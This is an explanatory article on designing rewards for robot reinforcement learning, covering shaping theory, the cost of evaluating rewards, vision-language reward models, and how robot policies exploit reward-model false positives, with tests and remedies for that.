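Each figure is the average of ten runs. A shorter delay sped up learning, but by far less than in the theory's worst case. Lengthening the delay from one action to five roughly doubled the training time, while the number of plans rose by a factor of about 65,000. Q-learning doesn't test every plan separately, because it uses its estimate for one state to update its estimate for the state before it.

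However, a short reward horizon doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform well. In Laud's thesis, another shaping reward gave the walker immediate feedback on every step by penalising it if its rocking and leg swings differed from target sizes. The walker learned easily when the targets were badly set, but it learned the wrong way of walking. With targets that were much too small, it learned quickly and then levelled off at about 3 m. With medium targets it reached 7 m, and without any shaping it eventually reached about 12 m.

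### How much a good hint can save

Better exploration algorithms than Laud and DeJong's exist, at least for small problems. Many are optimistic, meaning that they favour rarely tried actions by adding a bonus to them. This avoids the exponential number of steps that purely random exploration takes, but in the worst case the algorithm still has to visit every state. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this exploration a designer's hint can save.

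The hint is an estimate of the best return available from each state. It may be wrong, but the true value must never exceed β times the estimate, where β is at least 1. The algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the hint to scale its exploration bonuses and to cap its own estimates. Suppose the best possible return from the robot's position is 10, and β is 1.5. If turning left earns nothing immediately and leads to a place with an estimated value of 4, turning left can be worth at most 6. The algorithm isn't given the figure of 10, but its optimistic estimate for the best action stays at or above it, so the robot soon stops turning left and stops visiting any place it can reach only that way. With a vaguer hint and a β of 3, the cap would be 12, which is above 10, so the robot would have to explore the whole area.

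Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return lost over T attempts compared with always following the best policy. In simplified form, their theorem says

regret ≤ (a term that grows with log T) + (the usual bound, counting only the states that remain)

up to constant factors. The usual bound grows with the square root of the number of states times T, which makes the average loss per attempt proportional to √(states/T). If a hint rules out half the states, the robot therefore needs about half as many attempts to reach the same average loss, ignoring the logarithmic term.

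Their maze experiments are consistent with this. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where the robot started in the middle with the goal on the left and nothing useful on the right. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Inaccurate hints slowed learning considerably in the corridors, which have only a few routes to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid unless they were very inaccurate.

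A robot arm's tasks are very different from these mazes. The theorem requires a finite list of states and a reward function that the algorithm knows in advance, so the algorithm has to learn only the effects of actions. The designer must also supply an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of β everywhere, although Gupta and colleagues show how to choose β during training. More importantly, UCBVI-Shaped never adds this estimate to the reward, so the theorem doesn't cover what most roboticists do, which is to add a dense term and run a standard algorithm. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that there are established theoretical answers about when shaping preserves the best policy, but only limited ones about when it makes a task easier.

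A hint can also shorten the robot's planning horizon. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with a heuristic h, which is again a guess at the long-term value of each state, and change both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(next state)

new discount factor = λγ

Setting λ to 1 gives the original problem, and setting it to 0 makes the robot look only one step ahead and rely on the heuristic beyond that. A common rule of thumb puts the planning horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, but a λ of 0.95 lowers the discount factor to about 0.94 and the horizon to about 17 steps.

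Learning over 17 steps takes less data, but if the heuristic is wrong, the robot learns to solve the wrong problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ towards 1 during training. The heuristic's errors also matter more in some states than in others. Adding the same number to every state's value changes nothing, so the heuristic mainly needs to get the differences between states right. In a ten-state example, the value function of a random policy was a better heuristic than that of a short-sighted policy with a higher return, because the random policy's values followed the same trend as the true ones.

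Cheng and colleagues tested the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control, on five simulated tasks. One was a reaching task with a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. SAC struggled to learn it with this reward alone, but learned much faster with a heuristic based on distance to the goal and a shorter horizon. Across the experiments, adding the heuristic as potential-based shaping without lowering the discount factor made SAC perform even worse than it did with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to SAC's high sensitivity to the scale of the rewards, which shaping changes, and to the fact that shaping doesn't shorten the horizon over which SAC plans.

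### Rewards constructed for fast learning

Designers can also optimise a reward directly for learning speed. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) first generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. These 5,000 were equally faithful in that sense, but Q-learning learned the intended policy much faster with some than with others.

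Two properties help explain the difference. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and a larger gap leaves more room for error in the algorithm's estimates. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still the best. When it is low, even a robot that gives little weight to future rewards would choose correctly, which is similar to the benefit of a short reward horizon.

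Sowerby and colleagues used linear programming to find rewards with a large action gap for a chosen subjective discount. On the grid, their program reduced the step penalty from 0.04 to 0.0223 and the goal reward from 1 to 0.6119, while keeping the lava penalty at 1. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning ranked the correct action highest 88,364 times with the new reward, compared with 83,666 times with the original. The gain is modest, but the original reward was already sensible.

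The differences were larger on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95, the smallest action gap was about 0.0024, so tiny estimation errors could hide the right choice. A penalty of 1 per step raised the gap to 0.0485. The penalty also helped exploration. Q-learning started with all its estimates at zero, and the penalty pushed the estimate for any action the robot tried below zero, so untried actions looked better. With the goal reward, every estimate stayed at zero until the robot reached the goal by chance. Koenig and Simmons had shown in 1993 that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under such a goal reward, but only polynomially under a step penalty. Step penalties don't always make learning easy, though, since SAC struggled with one in the reaching task.

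Sowerby and colleagues also added subgoals to the chain, placing one at every third state and giving each a reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for ordinary states. Somewhat unexpectedly, Q-learning was slower with these subgoals than with none. It became much faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. A fully dense reward, with a different value for every state, could be better still, but another fully dense reward with an action gap close to zero did much worse.

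To run the linear program, a designer must already know the intended action in every state and the effects of all actions. A designer who knew this would hardly need reinforcement learning, so the work is more useful as a source of advice than as a method. *Tiered Reward* (2022) partly removes this requirement with a class of reward structures that don't depend on the details of the environment. It proves that these structures lead to Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another, and reports fast learning in experiments.

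### When dense rewards help

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the benefit of a dense reward depends on how often the robot already succeeds. *AtomicRL* (2026) trained a simulated arm on long tasks, starting from a policy trained on only a few demonstrations. With the paper's own learning algorithm, a reward for each completed subtask worked better than a denser reward for continuous progress. The paper's explanation is that dense rewards guide a robot that seldom succeeds, but later draw it towards small local gains and dilute the signal from finishing the task. Its method therefore steadily reduces the dense reward's weight during training. This fits the ten-stage arithmetic, in which the sparse reward is almost useless at first and becomes informative once the robot has some skill.

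*DenseReward* (2026) added a learned progress score to the success reward, scaled so that it wouldn't outweigh the success reward. The results were "competitive or improved" compared with the success reward alone. The gain may have been limited because the starting policy had already been trained on demonstrations from the same benchmark, which leaves less exploration to do.

Sometimes a dense reward speeds up learning without improving final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the target, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but performed equally well by the end of training. This reward is classed as sparse in the paper, but it uses the same combination of step penalty and goal reward that worked well on Sowerby's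 chain. So a reward of 1 for success, with no step penalty, might have done worse.

All of these results depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) compared its new method with an established algorithm, ReBRAC, on reaching tasks with a simulated arm. When ReBRAC received a distance-based reward instead of a sparse one, the gap between the two methods became 3.6 times smaller. The sparse reward had evidently hindered ReBRAC much more than it hindered the new method.

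In *RECREG* (2026), potential-based shaping slightly destabilised one algorithm in a small grid world, leaving it with a suboptimal policy. With another algorithm, the same shaping made learning collapse into the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. A different shaping term improved learning with both algorithms.

Optimisability is therefore a property of a reward and an algorithm together, and a reward tuned for one algorithm may not suit any other. It can even depend on the algorithm's starting values. On the 60-state chain, the step penalty encouraged exploration because all the estimates started at zero. If they had started at −100, trying an action would have raised its estimate to around −96, and the same penalty would have encouraged the robot to repeat whatever it had already done.

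## Computability: whether the reward can be measured cheaply

In a simulator, a reward function can read exact positions, velocities and contact forces with very little computation. Researchers call these values privileged information because the finished robot won't have them. The reward function can still use them because the reward is needed only during training.

For *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run. The policy received noisy readings of the robot's height, speed and joint angles, much as it would on a real robot, but the reward function used the exact values. The reward had eight basic terms, each a line or two of arithmetic, including one for matching the commanded speed, small penalties for joint torque and a large penalty for tipping over.

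The program has to do this arithmetic very often. The run used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, each of which took 24 steps before every update of the policy, and there were 1,000 updates:

4,096 × 24 × 1,000 ≈ 98 million reward evaluations

Training took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card, which works out at roughly 55,000 evaluations per second.

A designer who wants the humanoid to run gracefully might use a reward model, because grace is hard to write as a formula. A reward model is a trained network that scores success or progress, usually from camera images. At 10 milliseconds per image, scoring 98 million images one at a time would take more than 11 days. Finishing in half an hour would require scoring an image every 18 microseconds.

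There are several ways to reduce this cost. The speeds in this table are made up, but they give an idea of the savings:

| How the designer uses the reward model | Assumed speed | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 10 ms per image | 11 days |
| Images in batches | 100 ms per 256 images | 11 hours |
| One score per 10-second attempt, from the last image | 10 ms per attempt | 16 minutes |
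| One score per 10-second attempt, from a video | 1 second per attempt | 27 hours |
| A small copy of the reward model | 5 ms per 4,096 images | 2 minutes, plus making the copy |

Batching saves time because a graphics processor can score many images at once. Once the processor is full, a batch twice as large takes twice as long.

A 10-second attempt has 1,000 steps, so scoring only the whole attempt cuts the number of calls to the reward model by a factor of 1,000. But the robot then gets a single score for 1,000 actions, which brings back the credit assignment problem. As a compromise, *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses the reward model to give one score per short chunk of video.

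To make a small copy, the designer has the large model score a sample of images and trains a small network to reproduce the scores. Scoring 100,000 images at 10 milliseconds each would take about 17 minutes. The copy inherits the large model's mistakes and adds its own, especially in situations the sample doesn't cover, and a policy constantly gets into new situations during training. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on a larger scale in *RoboReward*. Their best labelling procedure chains several calls to language models and is too slow to run during training, so they used its labels to train a model that scores an attempt in a single pass.

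None of these times include rendering the images, which a reward based on the simulator's own numbers doesn't need.

### Measuring the reward on a real robot

A real robot may collect only a few hundred rewards in a session, so a reward model that takes a second per call is rarely too slow. But the reward is hard to measure because no program has access to the position of every object.

Designers can add equipment to measure the reward. In motion capture, cameras around the room track reflective markers, often to within about a millimetre. This works only in that room and only for objects that can carry markers, which rules out water and most food. The robot's own sensors cost nothing extra but may not measure the right thing. For example, a force sensor in the wrist can detect that a peg has hit something, but not whether it hit the bottom of the hole or the table.

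Sometimes a robot's built-in sensor is enough to measure the reward. In *Learning Ball Acquisition on a Physical Robot*, Fidelman and Stone prepared a team of Sony Aibo robot dogs for the 2004 RoboCup football competition. They wanted a dog to walk up to a ball and trap it under its chin. The camera in the dog's nose can't see a ball there, but the infrared distance sensor in its chest, though noisy, detects one reliably. The reward was therefore 1 if the sensor detected a ball under the chin and 0 otherwise.

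The policy had only four adjustable numbers, such as the distance at which the dog lowers its head. In each round, the dog tried eight settings of these numbers 12 times each, and the algorithm then moved towards the settings with the best average reward. Seven rounds took 672 attempts and about three hours, and raised the success rate from about 36% to 64%. The humanoid's simulator computes 672 rewards in about a hundredth of a second. Each average came from only 12 zeros and ones, so its typical error was 14 percentage points for a setting that works half the time, but this was accurate enough for the algorithm to improve the policy.

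The dog also reset the task by itself. After catching the ball, the dog kicked it towards open space, turned around to knock away any ball still at its feet, and went looking for the ball again. People only had to change the batteries until the robot broke down after the ninth round. Few tasks are this easy to reset. A robot that practises pouring coffee, for example, needs someone to refill the pot and wipe the table.

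If no sensor can detect success, a person can label each attempt. Lee and colleagues did this as a comparison when they trained a real arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt at most 70, so a person had to label at least 86 attempts per task. With this small amount of labelling, success rose from 5% to 75% on the monkey task and from 10% to 90% on the drawer task.

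Labelling becomes time-consuming when the robot needs more practice. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a single training run in simulation takes 5,040 attempts. At ten seconds per label, labelling them all would take 14 hours, and comparing several rewards would multiply that time.

A robot with an automatic reward may still need a person present. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to score a real robot arm's attempts and end each one when it succeeded, but someone still had to put the objects back. If that person is watching anyway, automating the success label saves them little more than a keypress. But a reward model can also score progress at every step, which no person could keep up with.

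### Success classifiers and progress estimators

The simplest reward model is a success classifier. The designer collects images of the finished task and of failures, labels them, and trains a network to output the probability that a new image shows success. The reward is 1 if the probability is above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 reward models, that a classifier can reliably reject only the kinds of failure its training examples cover. If the task is to put a toy on a towel and every failure in the training set shows an empty towel, the classifier may accept a toy held in the air above the towel as a success.

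Even an accurate classifier can give most of its rewards to failures when success is rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the classifier accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it rewards 45 of the 50 successes and about 48 of the 950 failures. Its accuracy is about 95%, but more than half of its rewards go to failed attempts.

A higher threshold removes some of these false positives but also rejects more real successes. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* sets the threshold at 0.85 and requires high precision, meaning that few rewards go to failures, while still recognising enough successes for the robot to learn from. The share of rewards that go to real successes should rise as the policy improves. At a success rate of 50%, the same classifier would reward 450 successes and 25 failures, provided the robot keeps failing in the same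 ways.

A progress estimator gives partial credit as well. Its training labels cost almost nothing if the designer already has successful demonstrations. In a demonstration of 40 frames, frame 10 gets the label 0.25, frame 20 gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. The network learns to predict these labels from the images, and its output, or the change in its output, becomes the reward. (It can also serve as the potential in potential-based shaping.)

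These labels measure time, which only roughly matches progress. If the demonstrator pauses for 10 of the 40 frames, the label rises by 0.25 while nothing happens. Successful demonstrations also rarely show the robot losing progress, for example by dropping the object, so the network has little chance to learn that its score should sometimes fall.

Several recent models try to correct this. ReWiND (2025) plays part of a successful video backwards and lowers the progress labels as it rewinds. That teaches the network that progress can be lost, although Liang, Lin and colleagues note that a real robot drops things forwards in time, unlike in the reversed video. SARM (2026) splits a long task into stages and estimates the current stage and the progress within it. This prevents an early achievement from taking up most of the score, but an error about the stage makes the rest of the estimate unreliable.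 VLAC estimates how much progress the robot has made between two observations, and adds a separate signal for completion.

### Reward models that read the instruction

Vision-language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of images and text, can take the task instruction as an input, so one reward model can serve many tasks.

The method that takes the fewest resources is to use an existing vision-language model without further training. GVL shuffles the frames of a video and prompts the model to estimate how complete the task is in each one. Without the shuffling, the model could just give later frames higher scores. TOPReward prompts the model to judge whether the robot has completed the task, and uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "true" as the reward.

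Other researchers train a vision-language model specifically to give rewards. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues needed examples of failure, but the large public collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so they paired the videos with new instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, before the robot had finished.

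RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5. On a benchmark of 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels, its 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 points on average. The best general-purpose model available at the time, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. Without the changed instructions and shortened videos, the average error of RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

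Lee and colleagues then used these scores to train the real arm on the monkey and drawer tasks:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, so the ten-percentage-point gap between RoboReward and a person on the drawer task is a difference of only two attempts, while the gap on the monkey task is five attempts.

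In simulation, reward models that were more accurate on recorded attempts also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Models that scored progress worked better than models that predicted only success or failure, even though the true success signal worked very well. RoboReward therefore grades progress on a five-level scale.

Robometer has 4 billion parameters and produces three outputs: progress at each frame, the probability of success, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The third output makes it possible to learn from failures, because it is hard to decide whether a robot that knocked over a cup had made 30% or 50% progress, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues could therefore train the model on more than a million attempts, many of them failed or clumsy.

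They measured how well the final scores ranked attempts at the same task, comparing pairs as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In scenes that were not in the training data, training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. RoboReward's smaller version scored 0.50.

On a real arm with a pretrained policy, 45 minutes or less of practice with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Each success rate comes from 20 test attempts.

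Larger reward models take more compute to run, and the evidence that they perform better is mixed. The larger version of RoboReward was clearly more accurate than the smaller one on RoboReward's own benchmark. But in a later comparison of 27 reward models and general-purpose models, Liang, Lin and colleagues found that the larger version of a model usually scored about the same as the smaller one.

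### Progress that follows the clock

Value-order correlation, a popular test of progress estimators, measures how closely estimated progress rises with time in successful videos. A perfect score is 1, which a program can get by ignoring the video and reporting the time. Robometer scored 0.94 in unfamiliar scenes. Flora-Rewarder, from *FLORA* (2026), scored 0.996.

Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots, including their failures. Annotators marked when the robot achieved each part of the task and when it lost that progress. The benchmark checks, at one-second intervals, whether a model's score moves in the right direction.

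| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of final scores | Share of real setbacks detected | Share of detected setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC, 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.12 | 29% | 12% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
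| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

(The two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, saw the whole video in order.)

Flora-Rewarder detects more setbacks than any other model in this table, but about five of every six it reports never happened. In its developers' test, it detected 53% of failed steps, and no competing model detected more than 12%. GPT-6.1 Sol raises far fewer false alarms but detects only a quarter of the real setbacks. Comparing two images at a time increases that to 36%, but then only a third of its reports are correct. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

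Putting an object in the wrong place is an especially hard setback to detect. Unlike a dropped mug, a mug set down carefully on the wrong shelf looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction. The wording of the instruction also matters. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the task can produce contradictory rewards for the same attempt.

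The final scores are much more useful. Among attempts at the same task, the best models scored the most complete attempt highest at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. This is good enough to pick the better recordings out of a large collection. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that training a policy requires much more, because the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well.

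### How false positives become targets

If a reward model wrongly accepts 2% of the failures in a fixed set of videos, it will wrongly accept a larger share during training, because the robot learns to produce the failures that earn reward. The brick-stacking arm learned to flip its brick for the same reason.

In an early example, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera. From the camera's angle, this looked like a grasp to the people comparing clips, so the reward model learned to reward it.

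Much newer models make similar errors on their own. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey in the air above a towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video, its description included the robot placing the toy on the towel. In another video, the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model again gave 5 out of 5 and described a successful grasp.

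*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task using only scores from a vision-language model that had not been trained for the task. The scores rose steadily, but the robot never completed the assembly. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores increased as robots discovered behaviour that only looked like progress. The paper's own reward model usually detected that the robot hadn't succeeded, and its failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

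Luo and colleagues found a failure that is easier to miss than a robot never succeeding, because the success rate rises at the same time. They told a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers and trained it with Robometer's success probability as the reward. Its success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but it also opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 11 points more often. When they used the simulator's exact measure of success as the reward, the success rate rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

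Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It had looked reliable beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the arm achieved very little, which are easy to recognise.

A standard formula explains why both outcomes became more common. If training rewards high scores but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result is

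new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies this with β = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and treats every attempt as if it had the average score of its group.

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
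| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Wrong-drawer failures can increase even though success scores highest, because they only have to score above the average of all attempts, which was 0.32. Training turned many low-scoring failures into successes and many others into wrong-drawer failures.

The problem also appeared on a real arm. Before training, the arm opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8% of attempts. Policies trained in simulation did so in 24% of attempts with Robometer as the reward and 10% with the exact measure. Success rose with both rewards, but as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns, a better policy doesn't by itself prove that the reward measures progress faithfully.

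### Checking and repairing a reward model

Designers can also use the formula to run a test before training. They let the untrained policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and compare the average scores. If a bad outcome scores higher than the attempts it would replace, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues applied this test in nine studies and it predicted correctly in all of them, although they made two of the predictions after training. In one study, the arm had to stack a red cube and leave a similar cube alone. The test predicted that stacking the wrong cube would become more common in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts with this error rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell to zero.

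The test needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts. At ten seconds each, labelling them takes 20 to 85 minutes, compared with 14 hours for labelling a full training run. However, the test can only find problems that already appear in the untrained policy's attempts, and training can create new behaviour.

If the test finds a problem, one remedy is to change the images being scored. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer no longer got credit for it, because the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. Success rose by 14 points, as much as with the exact measure, and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The method needs a simulator but no labels. A simpler rule, which cancelled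 the reward whenever another object moved, didn't work because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's own failures. The designer trains the policy for a while, looks through the attempts that scored well, labels the ones that actually failed, and adds them to the reward model's training data. Policy training then continues with the retrained reward model, and the designer repeats the process when the policy starts to exploit another error in it. Each round requires more labelling, but the labels go to the errors that most affect what the policy learns.

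There is good evidence that training on failed attempts helps. In a simulated test of Robometer, adding 1,929 failed attempts to the training data raised its ranking score on unfamiliar tasks from 0.74 to 0.92. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier on labelled outcomes from their own drawer task. Using it as the reward increased success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* uses demonstrations to improve the vision-language model's prompt instead of retraining the model.

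Retraining helps only if the person labelling the attempts can see what happened. More labels from the same camera wouldn't have corrected the hovering hand, because the labellers were making the mistake themselves. The researchers solved this by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

On a real robot, a second camera can make the reward more accurate. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested five reward models that accept several camera views as separate inputs, and all five became more accurate with the extra views. When a single camera didn't capture the important part of the scene, nearly every model became less accurate, and none of the models tested had a way to report that the view was inadequate for scoring.

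## The standard terms of a hand-written reward

Most hand-written robot rewards, like the one for the docking robot, are weighted sums:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each term scores one thing, such as speed, distance or torque. The usual terms have changed little in a decade. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) already rewarded simulated robots for being close to a goal, penalised every action slightly, and gave a negative reward and ended the attempt when a walker fell. In some tasks it added a bonus for being within a small radius of the goal.

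### A reward for a walking robot

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands over slopes and stairs. Their reward has nine terms:

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−(speed error)²/0.25) | 1 |
| Turning speed | exp(−(turning error)²/0.25) | 0.5 |
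| Vertical speed | −(vertical speed)² | 4 |
| Rolling and pitching | −(roll and pitch speed)² | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint speeds)² | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of the target joint positions)² | 0.25 |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Time in the air | sum over the feet of (seconds in the air − 0.5) | 2 |

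The weights differ by a factor of up to 200,000, partly because the terms have different units. The weights apply per second of simulated time, so a robot that follows its commands perfectly earns a reward of 1.5 per second from the first two terms.

Those two terms measure command tracking. They serve task fidelity directly because following commands is the task. Both are easy to compute in a simulator, but a real robot has no sensor for its speed over the ground. The robots in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a library of simulated tasks that its developers also tested on hardware, estimate it with a separate program.

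The torque penalty covers a part of the task that the tracking reward leaves out, which is that the robot should follow commands without overheating its motors. Suppose each of ANYmal's 12 motors applies 20 newton-metres. The penalty is then 12 × 20² × 0.00002, or about 0.1 per second, which is small compared with the 1.5 for perfect tracking. At 80 newton-metres it is about 1.5 per second, enough to cancel that reward. Squaring the torque therefore penalises extreme effort heavily while barely penalising ordinary effort. In one *MuJoCo Playground* task, an arm pushed a yoga block so fast that it exceeded the real robot's force limit and paused. After the developers added torque penalties, the arm behaved much as before but used less force.

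The action-rate penalty discourages jerky commands. It is the easiest term to compute on any robot because it needs only the policy's outputs and no sensor.

Both penalties reduce optimisability. An untrained robot gains almost nothing from moving, so a strong penalty can first teach it to keep still. Elle Miller's *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026) offers practical advice from a PhD student after three years of training robots. Miller reports mixed results with every method of smoothing motion and warns that limits and penalties can easily stop a robot from exploring.

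Posture and gait terms specify how the robot should move. Rudin and colleagues rewarded the time each foot spends in the air because longer steps look better. They did not specify a gait, and ANYmal always learned to trot, although it sometimes dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low until they adjusted the reward weights. Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

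*MuJoCo Playground* prescribes a gait for its humanoids. Each foot has a clock that completes one cycle per stride, and the robot gets more reward when the foot's height matches the height prescribed for that moment. The policy also receives the clock's reading, because the target height depends on it. Having an immediate target at every step helps the robot learn, but it loses reward when it departs from the prescribed rhythm, even if a quicker step would prevent a fall. The reward is therefore less faithful to the task whenever the designer's idea of a good gait is wrong. Foot height and contact are also harder to measure on hardware than in simulation.

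Survival bonuses and termination penalties both encourage the robot to stay upright. A survival bonus adds a constant at every step until the attempt ends, and a termination penalty subtracts a one-off amount when the robot fails. Both are trivial to compute once the designer has a test for failure. They mainly improve optimisability, because a robot that stays up gathers longer stretches of useful experience. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk and handle objects, the survival bonus has a weight of 5 and the task reward a weight of 10. A bonus that large reduces fidelity somewhat, because the robot earns it even while ignoring the object.

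Termination penalties can also backfire. Miller used to subtract 10 whenever a robot hand dropped a ball, but found that this could hinder learning. Ending the attempt already punishes the robot if it would have earned more by continuing. If continuing would earn a negative total, failing early becomes the best policy. *MuJoCo Playground* avoids negative totals in its walking tasks by raising any negative reward to zero. But a robot whose penalties exceed its rewards then gets zero whether it improves slightly or gets worse.

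### A robot far from its target

The tracking terms use an exponential kernel, a function that gives 1 for no error and falls towards 0 as the error grows:

reward = exp(−error²/σ)

The width σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Rudin and colleagues used 0.25. With a wider σ of 0.5, an error of 1 m/s earns exp(−2), or 0.135, and an error of 3 m/s earns exp(−18), or about 0.00000002.

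What matters for learning is how much the reward rises when the robot improves a little:

| Speed error | Reward, σ = 0.5 | Gain from 0.1 m/s less error | Reward, σ = 4 | Gain from 0.1 m/s less error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.61 | 0.120 | 0.94 | 0.021 |
| 1 m/s | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.78 | 0.038 |
| 3 m/s | 0.00000002 | 0.00000003 | 0.105 | 0.017 |

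With the narrow kernel, the tracking reward is almost flat for a robot that stands still under a command of 3 m/s. Starting to move adds only 0.00000003, while the torque and action-rate penalties subtract far more, so standing still gives a higher reward in the short run. Although this reward is dense, the robot would learn about as much from a sparse one.

The simplest remedy is a wider kernel. With σ = 4, the same robot gains 0.017, which is enough to learn from if the penalties are small. But the wider kernel gives the robot less incentive to be precise near the target, where removing the last 0.1 m/s of error adds only 0.0025 to the reward, an eighth of what the narrow kernel gives.

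Other formulas have longer tails. *Isaac Gym* (2021) trained a small simulated helicopter with 1/(1 + distance²), which still gives 0.1 at 3 metres and 0.01 at 10. Robot arms often use 1 − tanh(distance/s), where s sets the width. This reward is close to zero beyond a few multiples of s, so a gripper 20 cm from a cube earns 0.24 with the 20 cm width used in *GS-Playground* (2026), but only 0.0007 with a width of 5 cm. Miller warns that the robot will never find the slope if the tail isn't wide enough.

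Designers can also add a wide kernel to a narrow one. The average of the two kernels in the table gives a gain of 0.008 at an error of 3 m/s and 0.011 at 0.1 m/s, so the robot is rewarded for improving at both error levels. The second kernel adds one more weight to tune.

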